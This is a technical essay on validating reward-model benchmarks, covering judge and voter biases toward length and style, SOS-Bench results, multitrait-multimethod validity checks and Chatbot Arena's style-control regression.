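Suppose that each instrument has a 0.2 probability of working (r), that a broken instrument gives a positive report with probability 0.2 (a), and that the instruments test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, two positive reports from one instrument raise its probability to 0.88, and one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to 0.84. A broken instrument would rarely give two positive reports, so the second report is evidence that the instrument works. If a is 0.6, a broken instrument often gives positive reports, and the probability rises to 0.67 with two instruments but only 0.63 with one.

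This exception gives little support for running the same language-model judge twice, because the judge's errors aren't random. If it favours long answers in one run, it will favour them in the next. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones and found that varied evidence regained its advantage, although more independence still did not always increase confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. The objection applies well to language-model judges, since their verdicts presumably reflect both quality and style.

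### The available outcome measures and their biases

Someone validating a reward benchmark can use four kinds of outcome measure. The last column of the table gives a prediction for a benchmark that rewards only length. The entries for checked tasks and expert grading are based on how those measures work, not on experiments.

| Outcome measure | Likely bias | Relation to a benchmark that rewards only length |
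|---|---|---|
| Win rate from a language-model judge | Towards long and polished answers | Agreement |
| Human votes | Towards long and formatted answers, against refusals | Agreement |
| Tasks with checked answers | Against correct answers in an unexpected format or cut off by a length limit | None, or slight disagreement |
| Expert grading | Possibly towards thoroughness and the conventions of the field | Unclear |

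Recent evidence suggests that human voters share at least one bias with model judges, a preference for longer answers, so their votes may not correct for it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. It compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model that wrote each answer, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

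These are associations, and longer answers may well be better. When people compared two samples from the same model later in a conversation, length still predicted the rating, but by only 1.84 points. The ratings also date from late 2023, when the median answer in the dataset was 57 words long. People who now receive several pages may value an extra paragraph less. Still, anyone who treats human votes and a model judge as independent evidence about length needs to justify doing so, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the two share several biases.

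Safety tests and human votes have opposing biases on refusals. Many safety tests give credit for declining a dangerous request, so a policy that refuses too readily can do well on them, but it loses human votes. If a benchmark's scores correlate with both outcomes, a bias toward refusals is a poor explanation for the agreement. A developer could create a similar opposition for length by including prompts with a strict word limit, which a long-winded policy would fail.

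Expert graders can catch factual errors that ordinary voters miss, which should reduce the credit given to confident but wrong answers. But experts are expensive, and they may also favor answers that look thorough. Hiding which policy wrote each answer would not prevent this, because graders could still see how long the answer is.

None of these measures rules out general capability as the common cause, since a stronger base model may improve a reward model's results on all four. Addressing this requires varying the set of reward models instead of the measures. Lawlor and colleagues recommend comparing populations in which the suspected confounder is absent or works differently, and a set of reward models built on one base model is such a population.

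### SOS-Bench: a case where the measures diverge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether higher scores from language-model judges came with higher scores on tests with known answers. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in total, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. For comparison, they used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline.

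Before turning to SOS-Bench itself, they compared published scores for eight leading language models. HELM and LiveBench score answers against a known truth.

| Pair of measures | Kind of scoring | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Known answers, known answers | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | Model judge, human votes | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | Known answers, human votes | 0.68 |
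| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | Known answers, human votes | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | Known answers, model judge | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | Known answers, model judge | 0.40 |

Measures that score in similar ways agree best, which is the pattern a method effect would produce. Psychologists study such effects with the multitrait-multimethod matrix. But with only eight models, a 95% interval around the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, which includes 0.81.

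The training experiments give firmer evidence. Feuer and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset, with versions that had also gone through DPO. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

| Instruction dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
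| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

In all three cases the judge's score rose while world knowledge fell. The instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so those changes could be noise. Only the Magpie model clearly improved on safety, and it also had by far the largest gain on Arena-Hard.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Their experiment supports this for knowledge, and more strongly than their wording suggests, because judge preferences and knowledge scores moved in opposite directions. The conclusion is too strong for safety, since three comparisons can't establish that there is no relation, and the same model gained the most on both judge preference and safety.

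A further experiment shows why the measures might diverge. A smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, rescored the best Magpie policy's answers after they had been altered in several ways. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the policy's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Extreme compression can make an answer harder to use, so some of the 63% drop may be deserved. It is much harder to justify penalizing sarcasm about seven times as heavily as an important factual error.

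Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other criteria alongside an overall score. Across policies, the style rating correlated with the overall score at 0.999, the correctness rating at 0.88 and the conciseness rating at 0.11. These correlations are weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because each judge gave both the overall score and the separate ratings, and a favourable overall impression could have raised them all.

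That work used judges and policies from 2024. Judges have improved since, but newer ones do not always reach the right verdict for the right reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, examined models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Even for leading models of 2025, 20 to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, such as a complaint about a trivial fault when the real one went unnoticed. With only two options, a judge can often choose correctly without finding what is wrong. (Another language model decided which critiques were flawed, by comparing them with human ones. It agreed with hand labels on about nine in ten of a 49-item sample.)

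This matters for triangulation because a high rate of agreement between a judge and human voters does not show why they agree. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues repeated the SOS-Bench comparison, so it is still unclear how large the gap between judged and checked outcomes is for today's policies.

### Independent biases are hard to demonstrate

Triangulation depends on the methods having unrelated biases, but researchers seldom show that they do. They mostly infer it because the methods look different, and in science that inference has sometimes been embarrassingly wrong.

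In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after several kinds of chemical fixing, and in many species. Most biologists now think sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon call such a case pseudorobustness, meaning that the evidence looks diverse but depends on one shared step.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a similar failure in evolutionary theory. Twelve mathematical models, by biologists with differing sympathies, all implied that natural selection between groups was rarely important. Laboratory experiments on flour beetles then found that it had strong effects. Every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption was unfavourable to group selection. Nobody had noticed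 the assumptions, because they came from a shared habit of thinking about groups as mere collections of individuals.

In validation studies, the shared step may be training several judges on the same preference data or reusing the same prompts in several test sets.

Different physical or technical origins don't guarantee independence either. In an invented murder case from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects live in La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.50 to 0.60. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33. The verdicts of two judges could combine in the same way if a shared preference for style made them coincide more often when the benchmark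 was invalid. Stegenga and Menon do not suggest that such cases are common.

A validation study needs an outcome measure that can rule out a particular rival explanation, but its measures don't have to be independent in every respect. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong account of diversity of evidence. He favours an eliminative account, on which, roughly, a new line of evidence counts as diverse if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier lines did not. By that standard, adding an arithmetic test to a judged win rate is worthwhile even if the two share other biases, because the test can rule out the judge's preference for longer answers as the explanation for the agreement.

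The reply works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. The biologists with their twelve models would have passed any test they knew to set, and only a different kind of experiment exposed the problem. So a developer should still allow for some unknown shared bias, as the table of probabilities above does. In that table, a 20% chance of such a bias lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.85 for three measures, which is still well above the probability for one.

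### Disagreement has no agreed reading

When outcome measures conflict, a researcher can always say that the unwelcome one is faulty. According to Stegenga and Menon, the main advocate of mesosomes treated agreement among his methods as support and attributed disagreement to differences in experimental set-up. A benchmark developer could do the same by dismissing checked tasks as too narrow whenever their results disagreed with the judged results.

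Feuer and colleagues used BenchBench, a tool that scores benchmarks by their agreement with a chosen reference group. When the reference group consisted of tests with known answers, the best such test scored 2.2 and the best preference-based benchmark scored 0.69. When it consisted of preference-based benchmarks, the best of those scored 1.8 and the best test with known answers scored 1.4. Each type did best when it was the reference, and the researchers concede that the scores can't show which type to trust.

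In the Bayesian example, at least, we can calculate how a conflict among the measures changes the probability of validity. If two measures agree with the benchmark and a third does not, and their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.25 × 2.25 × (0.1/0.6) = 0.84. The probability of validity falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so the one disagreement outweighs the two agreements. The conflict also shows that the three measures do not always move together.

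But that calculation needs probabilities that were fixed before anyone saw the result. The main remedy Treur and colleagues propose is for researchers to write down what each method should show if the causal claim is true and if it is false, and which way each bias points, then register the plan publicly. For a reward benchmark, researchers might state in the plan that a correlation with judged win rates but not with checked answers will count as evidence of a shared preference for style. After that, it would be obvious if someone reclassified the checked answers as irrelevant.

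A study of blood pressure and heart disease shows how stating the direction of each method's bias can resolve a conflict between results. Three methods found that lower blood pressure reduces risk. The reduction was smallest in drug trials, larger in studies that followed people over time, and largest in comparisons based on genetic variants. According to Lawlor and colleagues, the main biases should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the follow-up studies, so bias doesn't explain why those effects were smaller than the genetic one. The order fits the length of exposure, since the trials lasted about 5 years on average and the follow-up studies 13, while people carry their genes for life.

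In reward model studies, how hard the developer optimises the policy is roughly equivalent to exposure. Researchers whose plan ignored this would misread the conflict between the best-of-n and PPO results for RewardBench 2 as a conflict between good and bad measures of quality.

### The measures may target different properties

A policy's score on checked mathematics and its share of human votes may measure different things. Treur and colleagues report the same objection from the social sciences, where critics have argued that very different procedures may not capture the same reality. If the two measures have different targets, a divergence such as the one in SOS-Bench may not reflect any bias. DPO might have made the Llama models more pleasant to use and slightly less knowledgeable, in which case each measure could be accurate for the quality it tracks.

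In SOS-Bench, Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it, and instruction following as a proxy for helpfulness. A policy that explained familiar facts more clearly would help its users but might not score higher on either. Length is similarly ambiguous, because at least some people seem to want longer answers. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues studied, 24% of people asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

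The altered answers limit this defence. Adding a false statement makes an answer worse on any ordinary understanding of quality, so a judge that barely reacts to one is missing a flaw that users would want it to catch.

A sensible way to narrow the claim made for a benchmark is to state which property its score is meant to measure and triangulate for that property alone. For example, a developer could compare accuracy on factual pairs with results from checked factual questions, expert fact-checking and votes from people who have been given the correct answer. All three are meant to measure correctness, but they are likely to fail in different ways. If accuracy agreed with all three, the benchmark would have good support as a measure of how well reward models recognise correct answers. The developer would still need other evidence to call it a measure of helpfulness.

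## Convergent and discriminant validity applied to reward benchmarks

Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. Convergent validity means that it agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with measures of different properties. A correlation between a benchmark and downstream results can supply only convergent evidence. For example, a benchmark's accuracy on factual pairs could agree with checked questions, expert fact-checking and informed votes, but agree just as closely with ratings of how polished the policies' answers are. A developer who measured only correctness would not discover this.

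### Construct validity

Some properties have no outcome measure good enough to serve as the standard. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test of such a property. It defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows up in their test scores.

Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The result needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its near-zero correlations with social class and career aims support the researcher's claim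 as much as these high correlations do, because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

A researcher needs at least a sketch of a theory to know which correlations should be high and which low. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have specified one, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

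### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a table. They start by observing that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because raters who liked a teacher marked everything up. This is a method effect, which is agreement that comes from how people measure rather than what they measure.

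A researcher who measures one trait by one method cannot separate the two influences. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and for the correlations between all the resulting scores. The matrix contains four kinds of correlation:

- **Same trait, same method.** These are reliabilities, which measure how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself.
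- **Same trait, different methods.** These are the validity values.
- **Different traits, same method.** Method effects push these up.
- **Different traits, different methods.** These should be the lowest, because the two measures have neither trait nor method in common.

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix. Meeting the first is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity.

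1. The validity values should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. A validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods.
3. A measure should correlate more with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

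Few of the published matrices they found met all four. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated 0.87, about as high as the wheel's retest correlations (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). Hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus.

### A two-by-two example

For a reward benchmark, the two properties could be how strongly a reward model rewards correctness and how strongly it rewards polish. The methods are benchmark pairs and policy outcomes. Each reward model then has four scores: its accuracy on pairs that differ in correctness, its accuracy on pairs that differ in polish, the correctness of its policy's answers and their polish. These are invented correlations between the scores:

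| | Benchmark, correctness | Benchmark, polish | Outcome, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, polish | 0.60 | | |
| Outcome, correctness | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Outcome, polish | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The validity value for correctness is 0.55. A validation study that reported only this number would look respectable.

| What the 0.55 should exceed | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Passes, given enough reward models |
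| Different properties, different methods | 0.50 and 0.30 | Passes, the first narrowly |
| Different properties, same method | 0.60 and 0.45 | Fails against 0.60 |

The criterion about patterns cannot be applied here because there are only two properties, with a single relationship between them. A pattern requires at least three properties.

The failure means that a reward model's accuracy on correctness pairs predicts its accuracy on polish pairs better than it predicts the correctness of its policy's answers. Something about the benchmark makes its two scores correlate. For example, both sets of pairs might use the same prompts or contain responses by the same few language models. Polish, with a validity value of 0.65, passes every comparison. These numbers are stronger evidence that the benchmark measures whether reward models favour polish than that it measures whether they favour correctness.

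Campbell and Fiske reproduce a real matrix with almost the same pattern, from verbal and pictorial tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. The validity values, which are the correlations for the same subject in different formats, were 0.61 and 0.51. They were higher than the correlations between different subjects in different formats (0.49 and 0.45) but lower than those between different subjects in the same format (0.63 and 0.64). The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the format for about 21% and the subject matter for about 11%.

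A failure against correlations within one method does not rule out validity. Campbell and Fiske describe passing this comparison as an ideal and note that unreliable measures can distort it. A benchmark with thousands of pairs gives stable scores, while a policy's results may change if the developer repeats the training run. Suppose the benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the outcomes 0.7. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, assuming that the measurement errors are unrelated. The validity value becomes 0.55/√(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.69, and the correlation between the two benchmark scores becomes 0.60/0.9 = 0.67, so correctness would now pass. Anyone who builds such a matrix should therefore repeat some training runs to measure how reliable the outcomes are.

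The number of reward models is a harder problem. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, note that psychologists developed several of their statistical techniques for a field in which testing hundreds of people is easy, whereas testing as many language models is not. Testing many reward models is harder still when each one needs its own trained policy. By a standard test for two correlations that share a variable, the gap between 0.55 and 0.30 would be significant at the 5% level with about 40 independent reward models, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.50 would need about 1,100. A narrow pass or failure in a study with 17 reward models is therefore very weak evidence.

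### Discriminant checks for a reward benchmark

A full matrix requires extra data, but some of its comparisons take little work. A benchmark developer could test discriminant validity with the length and capability checks proposed below.

**The benchmark should predict outcomes better than a length-only scorer does.** A length-only scorer uses the number of words in a response as its reward. To compare the two, the developer can compute L for each reward model, the percentage of benchmark pairs in which the model prefers the longer response, as the length-only scorer would. The benchmark passes if B correlates more strongly with D than L does.

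The five invented reward models that differed only in their length preference illustrate a failure of discriminant validity. If no pair contains two responses of equal length, their values of L are 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%. B and L both correlate perfectly with the win rate, so the benchmark predicts the win rate no better than a measure of length preference does.

Correlating with downstream results more strongly than a length baseline does is a weak test of a benchmark. The benchmark could correlate at 0.6 and the baseline at only 0.5, even though most of what the benchmark predicts comes from length. Partial correlation is a stricter test because it removes the part of both the benchmark and downstream rankings that length predicts. The choice of outcome also matters, because if a judge rewards length, the baseline may predict that judge's win rates better than an excellent benchmark does.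 That result would reflect a flaw in the judge rather than the benchmark.

**The benchmark should predict outcomes better than base model capability does.** Here the developer replaces L with a capability score for each reward model's base model, computed from a set of general tests as in *Safetywashing*. Reward models with the same base model get the same score, so in the RewardBench 2 experiment with PPO, this baseline would take only three values across 17 reward models. A useful benchmark should outperform the baseline because it can also distinguish between reward models built on the same base.

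A benchmark that fails this check may still be valid, but a developer could choose a reward model just as well from a leaderboard of base models.

The benchmark's correctness score should predict correctness better than it predicts polish. In the two-by-two example, the figures are 0.55 and 0.50, so the benchmark barely passes. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 already report separate scores for several skills. If their developers also had outcome measures for those skills, they could check whether each score predicts its own outcome better than it predicts the others.

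Measures of text quality have failed this kind of check before. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, compared automatic scores with expert ratings for summaries by 17 models. One automatic measure, G-Eval, prompts a language model to grade a particular quality. When GPT-4 graded coherence, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. With only 17 models, the order of these figures could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the coherence score measured coherence in particular. The experts also had some trouble separating coherence from relevance. A single expert's ratings of the two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 between different experts' ratings of coherence. Models newer than GPT-4 may separate these qualities better.

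Cronbach and Meehl suggest a way to estimate how much of a score is irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, a correlation of 0.50 between the benchmark's correctness score and the polish of policies' answers would mean that at least 25% of that score's variance is irrelevant. This estimate holds only if rewarding correctness and rewarding polish are unrelated by definition. If reward models that recognise correct answers also tend to recognise clear writing, some of the overlap is legitimate.

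Whether polish counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about questionnaires, where a tendency to agree with every statement may be unwanted by one researcher but be the trait another wants to study. A developer of a writing assistant might want a reward model that favours polish, and the benchmark in the example would be fairly good for that purpose.

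Passing all these checks would still not prove that a benchmark measures only correctness. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show that a measure overlaps little with particular other measures, but never that it differs from all others. A benchmark that outperforms length and capability could still owe its success to a preference for confident wording, if nobody has measured that preference.

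### Method effects across 56 model benchmarks

The largest recent test of these ideas in AI concerns benchmarks for language models, not reward benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, and compared the correlations for pairs with the same concept to those for pairs with different concepts.

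They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close and four on which answer format had distorted the scores, which left 48. They computed confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap over model families.

The capability benchmarks converged well but discriminated poorly. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. An analysis of individual questions led to the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either one ability score for two benchmarks together or a separate score for each. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Scoring reasoning and knowledge separately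 therefore helped no more than scoring two reasoning benchmarks separately.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and rankings on some refusal, bias and safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Because a label such as bias may cover several distinct things, Desai and colleagues do not take this disagreement as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed.

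One test for method effects compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. It used whether two benchmarks measured the same concept, and whether they had the same score format, to predict how closely they would agree.

| How the researchers divided the formats | Coefficient for same format | Coefficient for same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact match, free response with a model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
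| Model judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

When benchmarks were grouped into three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, and both coefficients were statistically significant. When they were grouped only as judged or unjudged, the format coefficient nearly doubled and sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

The result for judged benchmarks probably overstates the effect of the judge. The two-way division treats any two unjudged benchmarks as having the same format. If an unjudged reasoning benchmark and an unjudged comprehension benchmark agree because stronger models do better on both, the regression attributes their agreement to format. If most of the judged benchmarks concern refusal, the format variable also partly measures refusal. The three-way division is less affected by these problems, and format still has the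 larger coefficient.

The bias benchmarks had a related method effect. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring, including BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that developers often report as their only test of bias. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly.

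The relabelling test takes a benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks for the suspected concept and subtracts its average absolute correlation with other benchmarks that share its label. For accuracy on BBQ, with reasoning as the suspected concept, the difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. This result is more convincing because an earlier study had suggested the hypothesis. A fairness benchmark gave a similar result, with knowledge as the suspected concept, but the researchers had picked that hypothesis after seeing the benchmark's correlations.

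The same test applies to the two-by-two example. The benchmark's correctness score correlates at 0.55 with the other correctness measure and at an average of (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55 with the two polish measures. The difference is zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer the label "correctness" to "polish".

It is unknown whether method effects are as large for reward benchmarks. When similar language models judge both sides, as GPT-4 models did for *RMB* and Arena-Hard, the correlation between benchmark and outcome no longer compares different methods. Campbell and Fiske's matrix can still help. A shared method raises the correlations between different properties as well as the validity values, so the gap between them is more informative than their level. If a shared judge raised the correlations of 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.70, the benchmark would look much better validated but would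 distinguish correctness from polish no better than before.

### Causes, composites and general ability

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that correlations are the wrong place to look for validity. They consider a test a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test scores. They therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. A matrix of encouraging correlations could not show that a reward model scored an answer highly because the answer was correct.

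Correlations alone cannot establish a causal claim, but they can count against one. If a benchmark predicts outcomes no better than a word count does, a developer has little reason to believe that its scores depend on correctness. Reward models also make causes unusually easy to study directly, because a researcher can change one feature of a response and score it again. Fein and colleagues did this by lengthening correct solutions without changing the answers.

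Experiments can also test the whole benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl describe the argument that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their performance at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. A developer could similarly train several reward models to do better on the benchmark and check whether the policies trained with them improve. Correlations take less work, so developers can use them to decide which explanations to test this way.

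Another objection is that some properties are composites, whose parts need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. A low correlation between two of the signs would not make the score invalid. Cronbach and Meehl likewise warn that high agreement among a test's items can lower its validity if the theory of the trait doesn't call for such agreement. Helpfulness may well be a composite of correctness, clarity, tone and other things.

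When a quality such as helpfulness has several parts, researchers should look for agreement between measures of the same part, not between different parts. Two nurses who check the same baby's heart rate should agree, whether or not heart rate correlates with muscle tone. In a validation study, this means giving correctness and clarity their own rows in the matrix instead of a single row for helpfulness.

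Separate rows also keep researchers from misreading a low correlation. Suppose that correctness and clarity vary equally and independently across reward models. The benchmark weights them 80 to 20, the outcome measure weights them 20 to 80, and both measure them without error. The correlation between the two totals is only (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.47. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that one of the measures was faulty, when the two differ only in their weights.

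General ability can cause the opposite problem by making distinct properties look the same. If stronger base models produce reward models that are better at recognising both correctness and clear writing, scores for the two properties will correlate in every block of the matrix. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not account for such a general factor. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kearns in which simple factor models of benchmark scores tended to track language model size instead of specific capabilities.

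Campbell and Fiske had the same difficulty with the general factor in the mechanical and electrical tests. It might have reflected a real common skill, perhaps from experience in industry, or just the multiple-choice method both tests used. They concluded that nobody could interpret the factor without more dissimilar methods and more independent traits.

The refusal benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study suggest that benchmarks can distinguish two traits when they reward opposite behaviour. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model that declines every request does well on ordinary refusal tests. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, so general ability did not hide the difference between the two. Using a separate ability score for each improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. A reward benchmark could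 create a similar contrast by pairing short correct answers with polished wrong ones.

As another remedy, Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component of the benchmark correlations and examining what remains. For reward models, this could also remove real skill at judging answers. Comparing reward models built on the same base model avoids that risk, but it leaves fewer models to compare, and the conclusion may not hold for other base models.

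## Removing length and style before comparing rankings

A benchmark can predict outcomes better than word count does even when most of its agreement with those outcomes comes from length. To find out how much does, an analyst has to remove the part that length accounts for and examine the rest. The same procedures work for headings, lists and any other countable feature.

### Three places to adjust

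Response length can affect the reward model's scores, the scores that judges or voters give the policies, and which reward models rank high on both the benchmark and the downstream results. An analyst can adjust for length at any of these three points, but each adjustment answers a different question.

| What the analyst adjusts | What each data point is | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores | A response | Would this reward model rank answers better without its length preference? |
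| Outcome scores | A vote or a judged comparison | How would this policy do if its answers were as long as its opponents'? |
| The correlation | A reward model | Among reward models with the same length preference, do higher benchmark scores go with better outcomes? |

For the five invented reward models that differed only in length preference, none of the three adjustments leaves a correlation to compute. Without that preference, every reward model has a benchmark accuracy of 75%, and if the judge ignores length, every policy has a win rate of 50%. In either case, one column no longer varies, so the correlation is undefined. Adjusting the correlation itself gives zero divided by zero, because length preference predicts both columns perfectly.

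In a real study, a strong KL penalty might keep all the policies' answers equally long, whatever the reward models prefer, so adjusting the outcomes for length would change nothing. Length preference could still correlate with both columns for another reason. For example, older reward models might have a stronger length preference and also be worse in general. Only the third adjustment would correct for that.

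### Adjusting the reward scores

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the length from each reward. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 per word to answers of equal quality. Subtracting that amount lowers a 300-word answer's score from 2.0 to 1.4 and a 100-word answer's score from 1.8 to 1.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Fein and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same idea, removing a length direction from the activations.

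This kind of correction can improve a reward model, but it does little to validate a benchmark. The corrected reward model is a new model with its own benchmark score and downstream outcome. An analyst who corrects the rewards on the benchmark but keeps the policies trained with the uncorrected rewards is comparing one reward model's scores with another's results.

Besides shortening the answers, correcting the rewards during training can also change how training treats responses whose own rewards stay the same. Many current methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those whose reward is above the group's average. For example, three responses with rewards of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.69 have an average of 0.60. If the first is short and gets a bonus of 0.06, the average rises to 0.62. The second response is now below average, so training discourages it.

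Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied one published length correction to stored groups of responses. On average, 11.73% of the responses switched from encouraged to discouraged or the reverse. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, only 0.30% switched. Fine-grained rewards leave many responses close to the average, where a small shift can switch them. The paper's own method uses quality alone to decide which responses to encourage, then gives extra weight to the shorter ones among them.

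### Adjusting the outcome with style control

On Chatbot Arena, votes depend partly on how answers look. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the correction that the site introduced, which is now usually called style control. It adds a few terms to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the Arena Scores:

1. For each vote, record which two models competed and which one won.
2. Count four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.
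3. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum, then normalise the result so that the features are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.
4. Fit a logistic regression in which the log odds that A beats B are

   β_A − β_B + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄

   where the s terms are the four style differences.
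5. Rank the models by β, their estimated strength with style held constant.

The coefficient γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one writes an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale, a coefficient of 0.249 gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. On the Arena scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this advantage is about 43 points. The nine policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment covered a range of 44 points, so a one-unit difference in length could in principle account for nearly all of that range.

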